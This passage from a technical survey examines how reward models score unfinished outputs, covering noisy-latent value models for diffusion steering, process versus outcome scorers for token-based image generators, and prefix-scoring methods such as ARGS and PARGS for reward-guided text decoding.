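which is smallest at e = m / ‖m‖. Leaving aside the term for internal features, the resulting score is c · m / ‖m‖, the value function divided by the length of m. That length is 1 when the final image is certain and smaller when the possible images differ, so positive scores come out too high for uncertain states. A state with value 0.24 and ‖m‖ = 0.8 would score 0.30 and beat a rival certain to end at 0.27. The training for the aesthetic predictor adds an explicit term for the score itself.

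The generator's layers also receive an empty prompt during StitchVM's training, so the actual prompt enters only through c. At high noise, the prompt is more informative than the latent about the final image, so a forecast that ignores the prompt misses useful information.

### Accuracy at each noise level

The stitched models were tested on finished images with noise added to their latents. The table gives results for latents from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or a generator with the same latent space. The preference test uses the HPDv2 benchmark, where chance is 50%. In the caption test, the scorer must find an image's caption among thousands. "Direct join" means that a connecting network passes the noisy latent to the reward model's late layers, without any generator layers. HPSv3 is a larger preference model built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model.

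| Scorer | Original on clean images | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference test* | | | | | |
| HPSv3, StitchVM | 85.45% | 85.00% | 84.45% | 80.91% | 75.73% |
| HPSv2, StitchVM | 83.28% | 81.78% | 80.92% | 78.90% | 74.68% |
| HPSv2, direct join | 83.28% | 79.67% | 76.44% | 71.49% | 62.77% |
| DiNa-LRM | | 81.36% | 80.69% | 78.16% | 65.18% |
| *Caption test* | | | | | |
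| CLIP, StitchVM | 57.90% | 56.82% | 52.50% | 32.52% | 3.68% |
| CLIP, direct join | 57.90% | 42.62% | 21.14% | 2.78% | 0.08% |
| NoisyCLIP | | 46.07% | 32.71% | 6.14% | 2.11% |

Stitched HPSv3's agreement with people fell by only one point at σ = 0.5, where the latent is half noise. At σ = 0.9 it had fallen by almost ten points, but the model still agreed with people on three quarters of pairs. CLIP's caption accuracy was close to zero at that noise level. Very noisy latents seem to retain enough information to tell a better image from a worse one, but not enough to pick out one caption among thousands.

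The best evidence for using the generator's layers is the comparison between StitchVM and the direct join, which share the same reward model, latents and training losses. At σ = 0.75, StitchVM found the right caption 32.5% of the time and the direct join 2.8%, although the direct join trained for 15 epochs instead of 5. Information loss therefore cannot explain most of the direct join's failure. It doesn't explain all of StitchVM's decline either, since a version built on the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has the same latent space, reached 34.1%. A better scorer might reach a still higher accuracy, so an observed fall in accuracy is only an upper limit on the fall caused by information loss.

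The comparisons with rival scorers are less even. NoisyCLIP is CLIP retrained on noisy latents, and the version in the table is a reimplementation trained on a collection of 400 million images. It was already 11 points behind at σ = 0.1, where noise hardly matters, so much of the gap must have another cause. DiNa-LRM was within a point of stitched HPSv2 up to σ = 0.75 and fell behind only at 0.9. The tests also omit HPDv3, the benchmark that accompanies DiNa-LRM's training data. Liu and colleagues report 75.0% on it for DiNa-LRM and 64.7% for the original HPSv2, a weakness that a stitched copy of HPSv2 would share.

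### Steering with the stitched model

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) follows the gradient of the denoised estimate's score, which means backpropagating through the scorer, the decoder and the denoiser. A stitched model has a gradient with respect to the latent directly. The table compares the two on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with three different scorers as the target:

| Target and method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | CLIP score | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
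|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.95 | 5.31 | 0.283 | 28.86 | | |
| HPSv2, ordinary DPS | 0.96 | 5.27 | 0.335 | 28.94 | 52.8 | 56.4 |
| HPSv2, StitchVM | 1.22 | 5.43 | 0.348 | 28.95 | 16.5 | 26.0 |
| Aesthetic, ordinary DPS | 0.82 | 5.73 | 0.280 | 28.16 | 54.2 | 54.3 |
| Aesthetic, StitchVM | 0.98 | 5.87 | 0.282 | 28.43 | 14.7 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, ordinary DPS | 0.50 | 4.80 | 0.246 | 33.01 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
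| CLIP, StitchVM | 0.68 | 4.82 | 0.249 | 33.12 | 14.6 | 23.9 |

StitchVM did better on every measure shown. The 3.7-times speed-up reported in the abstract is for the aesthetic target. The speed-up was 3.2 times with HPSv2 and about 2.3 times on the larger generator.

The ImageReward column is the most useful because ImageReward was never the target. With HPSv2 as the target, ordinary DPS greatly raised the HPSv2 score but left ImageReward unchanged, whereas StitchVM raised both. With CLIP as the target, both methods pushed ImageReward and the aesthetic score well below those of unguided images, so a more accurate gradient did not stop the sampler from overoptimising a narrow score.

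For Feynman-Kac (FK) steering, which copies promising candidates and drops weak ones, the stitched model was an addition and not a replacement. The resampling weights still came from denoised estimates. During roughly the first 40% of the steps, each of the four candidates drew two versions of its next state, and StitchVM chose between them. The results on GenEval, the automatic test of prompt following, were:

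| Generator and target | Best of 4 | FK steering | FK steering with StitchVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, aesthetic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CLIP | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, HPSv2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, aesthetic | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
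| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, CLIP | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| FLUX.1, HPSv2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1, aesthetic | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| FLUX.1, CLIP | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Ordinary FK steering beat best-of-4 in four rows, lost in four and tied in one. When the target was HPSv2 or the aesthetic score, it did not beat best-of-4 on that score with any of the three generators. Singhal and colleagues had found FK steering ahead on every older generator they tested, though usually by a small margin.

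The version with StitchVM beat best-of-4 in all nine rows on GenEval and in six of the nine on ImageReward. It gained by far the most on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where best-of-4 was oddly weak. Choosing the best of four images by HPSv2 raised the average HPSv2 score only from 0.282 to 0.284 and lowered PickScore, another preference score. A possible explanation is that the four images came from a noise-adding sampler that produced worse images than the standard one, as Yu and colleagues observed with Flux. If so, part of StitchVM's gain may have come from offsetting the sampler's lower quality.

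FK steering approaches the intended distribution as the number of candidates grows, provided the next states come from the generator's own distribution. Keeping the better of two next states changes that distribution, and the weights do not correct for it, so this guarantee no longer applies. The extra choice is still computationally efficient, because the generator's early layers have to run on the chosen state anyway. On FLUX.1, eight candidates with six versions each matched the HPSv2 score of ordinary FK steering with 14 candidates and used a third less compute.

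### Scorers trained on human preferences

DiNa-LRM and the scorer in *DRM* learn from human preferences between pairs of finished images, rather than by copying an existing reward model. Training adds noise to both images in a pair and keeps the preference label. Because the label refers to the finished images, the scorer learns how likely each noisy latent is to come from the preferred image.

A scorer trained on preferences may rank states differently from one trained on final scores. Suppose state A will end with a score of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, state B will certainly end with a score of 1, and annotators always choose the image with the higher score. A has the higher expected score, 3 against 1, so regression would rank it first. But B wins 70% of the comparisons, so preference training would rank B first.

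Zhang and colleagues trained their scorer with the Bradley-Terry loss on 1.4 million pairs. At 512 × 512 pixels, its accuracy on HPDv3 was 74.0% on clean images, 73.0% at timestep 500 and 65.1% at timestep 750 (higher timesteps have more noise). They used it to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by drawing several versions of each next state and keeping the one with the highest score. With six versions, average ImageReward rose from 1.01 to 1.15, and the time per image rose from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds. Ordinary generation could produce three images in that time, but they give no best-of-3 result, so the benefit over choosing among finished images is unknown.

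Liu and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with an older one by Thurstone, in which the noise in people's judgements follows a normal distribution. They made its variance grow with the noise level σ:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (r(a) − r(b)) / √(2v) ), with v = 2σ² + 0.01.

A score difference of 1 then means a probability near 100% on clean images, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 71% at σ = 0.9. A network that receives the noise level could produce the same probabilities with a constant v by rescaling its scores, so varying v affects how training proceeds but not what the scorer can express. It also makes scores at different noise levels incomparable. The average score difference between preferred and rejected images rose from 0.27 at σ = 0.01 to 1.41 at σ = 0.8, although the scorer's choices were less certain at the higher noise level.

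The range of noise in training mattered more than the formula:

| Noise level in training | Variance v | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | constant | 74.4% | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| Always 0.2 | constant | 74.7% | 62.9% | 66.3% |
| Always 0.7 | constant | 73.3% | 73.8% | 68.8% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | constant | 75.1% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | grows with noise | 75.0% | 82.1% | 71.5% |

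All five versions did about equally well on HPDv3, which resembles the training data, but they differed by up to 23 points on HPDv2. Training with varied noise apparently made the scorer rely on features that are also useful for other collections of images. Some of the difference may come from the test, though, because DiNa-LRM by default adds noise at level 0.4 before scoring, and a scorer trained only on clean images had no such noise in its training data.

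DiNa-LRM was most accurate on moderately noisy images, with noise levels between about 0.3 and 0.7, and less accurate on clean ones. Because adding noise to an image cannot add information about it, the lower accuracy on clean images must come from the scorer, perhaps because a denoiser's features at very low noise mostly describe fine detail. Zhang and colleagues retrained all the generator layers they kept, and their scorer did not show this pattern.

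Training a generator against DiNa-LRM exposed biases in DiNa-LRM's scores. After 780 steps of reinforcement learning, the generator added people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none and drifted towards an anime style. Noise-aware training does not remove such biases, which affect the scores of finished images as much as those of noisy ones.

According to *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, NoisyCLIP and *LatSearch*, the video method that scores latents without decoding them, instead learn to convert a noisy latent into an input for a finished-image reward model. The converted input still differs from the clean images the reward model was trained on, so the reward model needs substantial retraining. The direct join in the table of accuracies has a similar weakness because it also has no generator layers to handle the noise.

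### Uncertainty that differs between candidates

In DiNa-LRM's formula, the variance v depends only on the noise level. The candidates in a search are usually at the same noise level, so v is the same for all of them and cannot affect which one the search keeps. But one latent may already determine the whole composition, while another at the same noise level could still turn into several quite different images.

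Suppose a search has one candidate that will certainly score 0.5 and enough compute to finish one more. Candidate C will certainly score 0.45. Candidate D will score 0.8 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected score is 0.4. Finishing C gains nothing, because the best image still scores 0.5. Finishing D raises the expected best score to (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. A search that used a scorer that outputs only the expected score would choose C.

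A scorer can learn this spread if it has a second output, v(x_t), and trains on the loss

L = (r(x_0) − f(x_t))² / (2 v(x_t)) + ½ log v(x_t).

For a fixed state x_t, the best f is the value function and the best v is the variance of the final score given x_t, which is the information loss for that state.

The scorer's own error is a separate kind of uncertainty, and a search should treat it differently. Suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The best estimate of a candidate's value is then its score divided by 1 + τ². A score of 1.5 with τ = 1 becomes 0.75, and a score of 1.2 with τ = 0.3 becomes 1.10, so the order reverses. If τ is the same for every candidate, all the scores shrink by the same factor and keep their order. The loss above does not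 train a scorer to predict where its own errors are large. Disagreement between several independently trained scorers is one possible signal of large errors.

Liu and colleagues measured how much DiNa-LRM's output depends on the particular noise drawn. They took 1,000 image pairs and added noise to each ten times. At σ = 0.8, the decision from a single draw differed from the majority decision for its pair 6.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% near σ = 0. These averages do not show which pairs were unstable. The test also cannot be run during generation, because there is no finished image to add fresh noise to.

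### Artificial noise and the generator's own states

StitchVM, DiNa-LRM and the scorer in *DRM* are all trained on finished images with noise added. This takes little compute, since one image provides training examples at every noise level without running the generator. But the examples match the states the scorer is given in use only if the generator is exact, meaning that its noisy states have the same distribution as noised training images and lead to the same range of finished images.

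Actual generators depart from this in several ways. Their networks make errors, which build up over the steps. Most also use classifier-free guidance, which changes the distribution to make images follow the prompt more closely. StitchVM's DPS and FK steering experiments with Stable Diffusion 3.5 used a guidance scale of 4.5, but the scorer's training did not account for it. Steering moves the states further because it selects those the scorer rates highly.

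The accuracies in the earlier table don't measure the effect of this mismatch, because the test images also had artificial noise. The DPS and FK steering results are indirect evidence that the scorer still works on generated states. None of the three papers reports a direct test, which would train one copy of a scorer on artificially noised images and another on states saved during generation, then compare how well each ranks the outcomes of new runs.

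Baraldi et al. and Yu et al. avoided the problem by fine-tuning their scorers on states from real runs. This requires a complete generation for every training image, and the labels reflect the sampler, number of steps and guidance scale used in those runs.

### Transfer to other generators and samplers

A scorer that takes latents as input is tied to a latent space. In another generator's latent space, the same numbers represent a different image, or the latent may not even have the right shape. Transfer works well between generators that share a latent space. A StitchVM built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium steered the Large model almost as well as one built on Large. GenEval differed by at most 0.02 in either direction, and the largest loss was in ImageReward, which fell from 1.20 to 1.10 with CLIP as the target. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Large using DiNa-LRM, which was trained on Medium's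 layers, and PickScore rose during training even though it was not part of the reward.

Each new latent space requires a new scorer. StitchVM can produce one in tens of GPU-hours at most and without labels, while Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on 64 GPUs with 1.4 million labelled pairs. Stitching also needs a reward model with layers to join, so it cannot convert a score such as an image's compressed file size unless someone first trains a network to imitate that score.

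Training on artificially noised images does not involve a sampler, so the scorer isn't tied to a particular number of steps. In StitchVM's DPS and FK steering experiments, the generators ran with 28, 40 or 100 steps. Whether the generator adds noise during sampling matters more, because it changes what the score means. In the earlier example where x_0 is +1 or −1, let the reward be x_0 and take the state x_t = 0.1 at t = 0.7. The value function there is tanh(0.3 × 0.1 / 0.49) ≈ 0.06. From this state, an exact noise-adding sampler ends at +1 in 53% of runs, so its average reward is also about 0.06. A deterministic sampler always ends at +1, because its paths cannot cross from the positive side to the negative, so the scorer's output of 0.06 is far from the actual reward of 1.

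The order of states is still correct in this example, because higher values of x_t have higher scores under both samplers. A search that only compares candidates would therefore still work. With real images, even the order may not carry over.

### Choosing the noise level

When a scorer supplies the reward for training a generator, developers can choose how far to run each generation before scoring it. The choice involves a trade-off between bias and variance. The variance of the final score splits into two parts,

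Var[ r(x_0) ] = Var[ V(x_t) ] + E[ Var[ r(x_0) | x_t ] ].

At noise level t, only the part of the output determined so far is visible. If training stops each run there, it can favour states with a high expected score but cannot reward anything determined later. The resulting bias grows with the noise level. Stopping later reduces the bias but takes more compute per run, so the same compute budget covers fewer runs and the training signal varies more by chance. Training must also adjust more denoising steps from that limited sample.

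*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* tested its noisy-latent scorer, StitchVM, with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that normally scores finished images. In the StitchVM version, each run stops early, StitchVM scores the latent, and training uses only noise levels above the stopping point. On a 25-step schedule, stopping at a random step from 2 to 12 gave consistently worse results. Stopping between steps 12 and 17 gave the best balance of quality and computation. Widening the range to steps 12 to 25 slowed training, and stopping between steps 20 and 25 was less stable.

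Training with steps 12 to 17 took 85 GPU-hours instead of 192 and produced nearly the same scores, including 0.68 on GenEval compared with 0.67. The original reward models scored the finished images in both cases, so the comparison does not depend on the stitched model's scores. The best range probably depends on the reward. Object counts and layout become fixed before texture does, so stopping later would suit a reward for fine detail.

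## Scoring partly decoded images in token-based generation

Some image generators predict discrete tokens instead of removing noise. A tokenizer represents each patch of an image as a token from a fixed vocabulary, and the generator predicts these tokens from the prompt. Partway through, the image has missing patches. *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring such unfinished images with scoring finished ones, using one generator and one benchmark. CoT stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning of language models that inspired the experiment.

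### An ORM and a PRM for the same generator

The generator, Show-o, fills the token grid in 18 steps. It starts with every position masked. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and masks the rest again. Decoding the tokens at any step gives an intermediate image with some regions still unresolved.

The scorer was LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. As an outcome reward model (ORM), it received a finished image and its prompt and judged whether the image accurately represented the prompt. The probability of "yes" was the score, and the search kept the highest-scoring of 20 images. As a process reward model (PRM), it answered nearly the same question about intermediate images. At each step, the search scored 20 candidates and continued only from the one with the highest probability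 of "yes".

Guo and colleagues tried both versions, first with prompting alone and then after fine-tuning. They wrote 13,000 prompts from GenEval's templates and removed any that overlapped with the test. They trained the ORM on 288,000 finished Show-o images labelled "yes" or "no", and the PRM on 300,000 intermediate images. To label an intermediate image, they ran Show-o to the end four times from that state and wrote "yes" if at least one result was good, a method they took from mathematical reasoning.

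| Scorer | Two objects | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | GenEval overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one image | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Prompted ORM | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Prompted PRM | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned PRM | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The ORM raised the GenEval score by 8 points without training and by 10 with it. The PRM didn't raise the score when prompted, and raised it by 2 points after fine-tuning. That gain may be due to chance, because GenEval has just over 500 prompts, and with one image per prompt an overall score has a standard error of about 2 points. The PRM also took far more computation, since scoring 20 candidates at 18 steps takes 360 calls to the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 for the ORM.

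### Why the PRM added so little

Guo and colleagues give two reasons. Early images are too blurred for the scorer to recognise their content or compare it with the prompt. Late images are too similar for the scorer to tell apart. *Visual-CoG* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also uses Show-o, likewise describes intermediate images as too blurry or incomplete to score directly. Its training reward instead compares how the generator and a teacher model reconstruct masked patches.

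Late images are similar partly because the search keeps one candidate per step, so all the candidates at step 12 share whatever the first 11 steps fixed. If the early choices are close to random, the remaining steps only produce variations of one ordinary image, which would explain why the prompted PRM scored the same as using no scorer.

Choosing at every step would be very effective if the scores were accurate. Suppose the final score is normally distributed and each of the 18 steps contributes an equal, independent share of its variance. The best of 20 finished images is then 1.87 standard deviations above average, while choosing with perfect forecasts at every step would produce an image 1.87 × √18 ≈ 7.9 standard deviations above average. The step-by-step search would therefore match perfect selection among finished images even if its scores correlated with the candidates' true values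 at only 0.24. Real steps are not equal or independent, but the result suggests that the PRM's scores carried almost no information about which candidate was better.

Fine-tuning on 300,000 examples barely helped, whereas Baraldi and colleagues' video scorer improved greatly after training on 1,000 pairs. Information loss may be part of the reason, because Show-o samples new tokens at every step and an early grid leaves most of the image undecided. The labels may also contribute. If completions from a state succeed with probability p, the label is "yes" with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. That is 94% for p = 0.5 and 99.99% for p = 0.9, so states with an even chance of success get nearly the same labels as states with a very good one. Accuracy at individual steps would show how much each cause matters, but Guo and colleagues don't report it.

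### PARM

To avoid scoring images that are too blurred or too similar, Guo and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision on a new set of 400,000 examples. They call the result the Potential Assessment Reward Model (PARM). It starts with 20 separate runs of the generator and performs three tasks:

1. **Clarity judgment.** At each step, PARM answers whether the image is clear enough to judge. If not, the run continues without a score.
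2. **Potential assessment.** Once an image is clear enough, PARM answers whether it can still become a good final image. A "no" ends the run.
3. **Final selection.** PARM scores the finished images of the surviving runs, and the search returns the best one. If no run survives, it returns the one with the lowest probability of "no".

Guo and colleagues assigned the clarity labels by step number. Show-o usually produces its first clear image between steps 8 and 12, so they labelled images after step 11 "yes" and images before step 10 "no". PARM therefore learned what late images look like, and its own forecasts may become reliable at a different step. A fixed rule to start judging at step 11 might work as well, but the reported comparisons do not include one.

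For potential assessment, each intermediate image gets the label of the finished image from the same run. From these labels, PARM learns to estimate the probability that the run will end well, which is the value function when the reward is 1 or 0. This labeling avoids the saturation that occurs when one success in four attempts is enough for a positive label.

As a verifier for the unmodified generator, PARM raised GenEval from 0.53 to 0.67. The headline gain of 24 points also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator to assign higher probability to good images than to bad ones. Guo and colleagues ran DPO twice, the second time on new images from the improved generator:

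| Training of Show-o | No verifier | Fine-tuned ORM | PARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Iterative DPO with the verifier as an extra reward | | 0.75 | 0.77 |

When the ORM replaces PARM, the full procedure gains 22 points instead of 24. On the unmodified generator, PARM leads the fine-tuned ORM by 4 points. Guo and colleagues give this lead as 6 points, but that is PARM's lead over the prompted ORM. On two generators that produce tokens one at a time, PARM scored higher than the fine-tuned ORM, with 0.46 against 0.39 on LlamaGen and 0.91 against 0.89 on Janus-Pro.

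Pruning only discards candidates, so it can contribute to this lead only by removing images that the final scorer would wrongly have chosen. PARM's final scorer may also be better than the ORM because it was trained on three tasks. Nearly half of the 4 points comes from attribute binding (giving each object its own colour), where fine-tuning had lowered the ORM's score from 0.39 to 0.33. Testing PARM's final selection on all 20 images would distinguish between the two explanations.

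An extended version, PARM++, also describes what is wrong with the chosen finished image and has the generator redo it up to three times. On a copy of Show-o fine-tuned to accept such feedback, these revisions raised PARM++'s score from 0.61 to 0.70 but required more generation.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting to score each candidate until its image is clear protects good candidates from bad scores, but every candidate must run at least that far. If all 20 become clear at step 11 and half survive, the search takes 20 × 11 + 10 × 7 = 290 generator steps instead of the 360 needed to finish all 20. If only one survives, the search still takes 227 steps, 37% fewer than 360.

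Running the scorer can easily use up the computation saved. Asking about clarity at each of the first 11 steps and then about potential takes 12 calls per candidate, or 240 for 20 candidates, before the final selection. The ORM needs 20 calls. Show-o has 1.3 billion parameters and the scorer has 7 billion, so a call may take more computation than the generation steps it avoids. Asking only from step 8 onwards would remove most of these calls. Guo and colleagues compare the verifiers using the same number of candidates for each, so their results show better selection but don't establish better use of computation.

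### Scale-by-scale generation

PARM differs from the PRM in its labels, search and final selection, as well as in when it starts scoring. *TTS-VAR* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested timing more directly. Its generator, Infinity, builds an image at 13 scales, starting with a single token for the whole image and adding corrections on finer and finer grids. An intermediate image is therefore complete but coarse. Later scales cannot change the tokens already chosen.

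Adding one round of resampling by ImageReward score to best-of-2 and best-of-4 made the final images worse than plain best-of-N at scale 3, but somewhat better at later scales. At early scales, the highest-scoring intermediate image rarely became the best finished image, and the scores became useful from about scale 6. With the scorer and the search unchanged, these results support waiting until later scales to resample.

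Even well-timed scores added little when the number of candidates stayed the same. Resampling at scales 6 and 9 raised GenEval from 0.709 to 0.713 with two candidates and from 0.724 to 0.728 with four. The complete method, TTS-VAR, gained more by starting eight times as many candidates as it finishes. At scales 2 and 5, it groups images with similar structure and keeps one from each group, without any quality score. It uses ImageReward only at scales 6 and 9.

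| Finished images | Best-of-N | TTS-VAR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.709 | 0.740 |
| 4 | 0.724 | 0.744 |
| 8 | 0.736 | 0.753 |

The extra candidates take little computation because coarse grids have few tokens. Waiting therefore takes much less computation with Infinity than with Show-o, whose early steps need about as much as its late ones. Chen, Chu and colleagues report that TTS-VAR beats best-of-N with less than half the computation. *Inference-Time Scaling for Visual AutoRegressive modeling by Searching Representative Samples* (2026) describes another search on Infinity. This search favours samples from dense regions of the generator's distribution, though it remains unclear why these should be better images.

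### Row-by-row generation

LlamaGen and Janus-Pro generate tokens row by row, so a partial image is a sharp upper section with nothing below it. A missing object may still appear in the lower half, but an extra object that has already been generated cannot be removed. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Progress by Pieces*, therefore asked a vision-language model only whether each partial image was already impossible to complete correctly. Their search method, GridAR, checks candidates when a quarter of the image has been generated and again at half, and replaces the impossible ones with copies of others. It does not rank the rest at these checks because, as in PARM, candidates are not compared until the image shows enough to justify a preference.

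With eight candidates, GridAR scored 0.88 on GenEval with Janus-Pro, compared with 0.86 for best-of-8. On T2I-CompBench++, a larger set of prompts about attributes and relations, GridAR with four candidates averaged 0.564 in 36.5 seconds, while best-of-8 averaged 0.493 in 49.1 seconds. Much of that gain seems to come from rewriting the prompt halfway through generation to describe what the lower half of the image should contain. Rewriting it before generation gave 0.502, and not rewriting it gave 0.475.

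In *ScalingAR*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider partial images of this kind too unstable to score, so they prune them using the generator's uncertainty about its next token instead. This raised LlamaGen's GenEval score from 0.32 to 0.36. The advantage over best-of-N is doubtful, because their best-of-N baseline scored only 0.15, whereas best-of-N improved LlamaGen in tests by Guo and colleagues and by Park and colleagues.

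### Changing the order of the tokens

In *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) changed what the tokens represent by using FlexTok, a tokenizer trained to reconstruct the whole image from any number of leading tokens. Its first token fixes a broad subject, such as plants or furniture, and later tokens add detail. A partial sequence decodes to a complete image, so ordinary scorers receive images close to their training data.

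Gao and colleagues compared two 3.4-billion-parameter generators with the same architecture, training data and training computation, one using FlexTok and the other a conventional grid. Best-of-N improved both by similar amounts. Beam search, which kept five partial images at a time, helped the FlexTok model much more than the grid model, which improved only marginally. On GenEval prompts with two objects, it raised the FlexTok model's accuracy from 48% to 81%. Completing each partial image before scoring it helped the grid model, but best-of-N did better with the same computation. Guo and colleagues' negative result for the PRM therefore depends on how Show-o orders its decoding and does not extend to every token-based generator.

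A bound in the same paper helps explain the difference. Let B_t be the largest gap at step t between a partial image's score and the best score any completion of it can reach. If the search drops the path to the best image at step t, its final loss Δ satisfies

Δ ≤ 2B_t + η,

where η is what the search loses after that step. One B_t covers underrating the dropped image and the other covers overrating the one kept in its place. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, and no completion is farther than ε_t from the partial image, then B_t ≤ Lε_t. Tokens that settle the layout first should make ε_t shrink sooner. The guarantee is loose, because ε_t concerns the farthest completion and FlexTok's training reduces an average distance. A first token for "plant" still allows very different photographs.

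*Improving Flexible Image Tokenizers for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) applies the same idea by scoring images decoded from 64 of 256 tokens and finishing only the chosen one. For eight candidates, this takes 8 × 64 + 192 = 704 tokens instead of 2,048. These counts exclude decoding, and FlexTok's decoder runs several denoising steps for every partial image scored. Gao and colleagues identify this as a bottleneck, but their main measure of computation counts only token predictions and calls to the scorer.

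## Scoring text before it is finished

A language model ordinarily chooses each token by its own probabilities. Reward-guided decoding adds a scorer to that choice. For a prompt x and the text so far y, each candidate next token v gets

score(v) = log π(v | x, y) + w · r(x, y + v),

where π is the language model's probability, r is a reward model's score for the prefix that ends in v, and w is the weight of the reward. The decoder computes this for the k most probable tokens and appends the one with the highest score, or samples a token with probability proportional to exp(score). Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. Their log-probabilities differ by 1.10, so with w = 1.5 the less probable token wins if its prefix scores more than 0.73 points higher.

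The language model stays unchanged, so a developer can switch reward models without retraining it. But r has to score a reply that breaks off after v, often mid-sentence.

### ARGS

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) used an ordinary reward model for r, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on whole replies. The training data were HH-RLHF, about 112,000 pairs of replies that crowd workers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The generator and the reward model were both based on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

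With w = 1.5 and k = 10, ARGS's average reward was 19.6% higher than that of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This reward was measured with the same reward model that guided ARGS. In a separate check on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the ARGS reply better than or equal to the greedy one 64% of the time, and better than or equal to a reply from ordinary random sampling 54% of the time. Both figures count ties in ARGS's favour, so the 54% does not show that ARGS won more often than it lost.

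On another dataset, with a smaller generator, ARGS averaged a reward of 5.98. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning method for training a generator against a reward model, reached 5.88, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) reached 5.65.

The average reward rose with the weight w up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole reply. The same model scored both the prefixes and the finished replies, so the fall suggests that its prefix scores did not perfectly predict its final scores.

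### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on whole replies may give any score to a prefix. The proof treats the score of a text as the sum of the rewards for its tokens. Training determines the sum for a whole reply but not how it divides among the tokens. If a three-token reply scores 3, the token rewards could be 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, or 5, −4 and 2. The two-token prefix would then score 2, 0 or 1, with the same training loss each time.

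In the paper's example, the reward model gives every prefix a score of zero and every finished reply the correct score. This model has the lowest possible loss, but in reward-guided decoding it adds zero to every candidate's score until the last token, so until then the decoder chooses as if there were no reward model.

Rashid and colleagues also had two people pick the more promising summary in each of 40 pairs of real summaries. Ten pairs were whole, and the rest were cut at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, with ten pairs at each. Leaving out ties, a whole-reply reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the whole ones. Ten pairs per length are too few to measure the drop, but the results resemble Nikulkov's, in which seven reward models were close to chance halfway through a reply.

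### Prefixes that inherit the reply's label

The repair is to train on prefixes too. If annotators preferred reply y_w to reply y_l, Rashid and colleagues assume that the first i tokens of y_w are also preferable to the first i tokens of y_l:

L_i = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w[1..i]) − r(x, y_l[1..i]) ) ].

The resulting decoder, called PARGS, needs no new annotation, and a random sample of prefixes is enough for training. On a summarization task, a training set 1.5 times the size of the original produced nearly the same reward as one twice the size.

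Many inherited labels look wrong in isolation, since a good reply and a bad one may begin with the same words. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, however, the trained scores satisfy

σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = P( the reply that continues a is preferred to the reply that continues b ),

where the probability refers to replies in the preference dataset. The score is therefore a forecast of which reply will win, like the one Baraldi and colleagues' video scorer learned from partly denoised videos. "Flexible enough" includes an assumption about the data, because one number per prefix can't reproduce every set of pairwise probabilities. If continuations of a usually beat those of b, b's usually beat c's, and c's usually beat a's, no scores fit all three.

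Rashid and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. A separate whole-reply reward model graded 100 outputs for each method:

| Method | Reddit summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | 0.21 |
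| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | |

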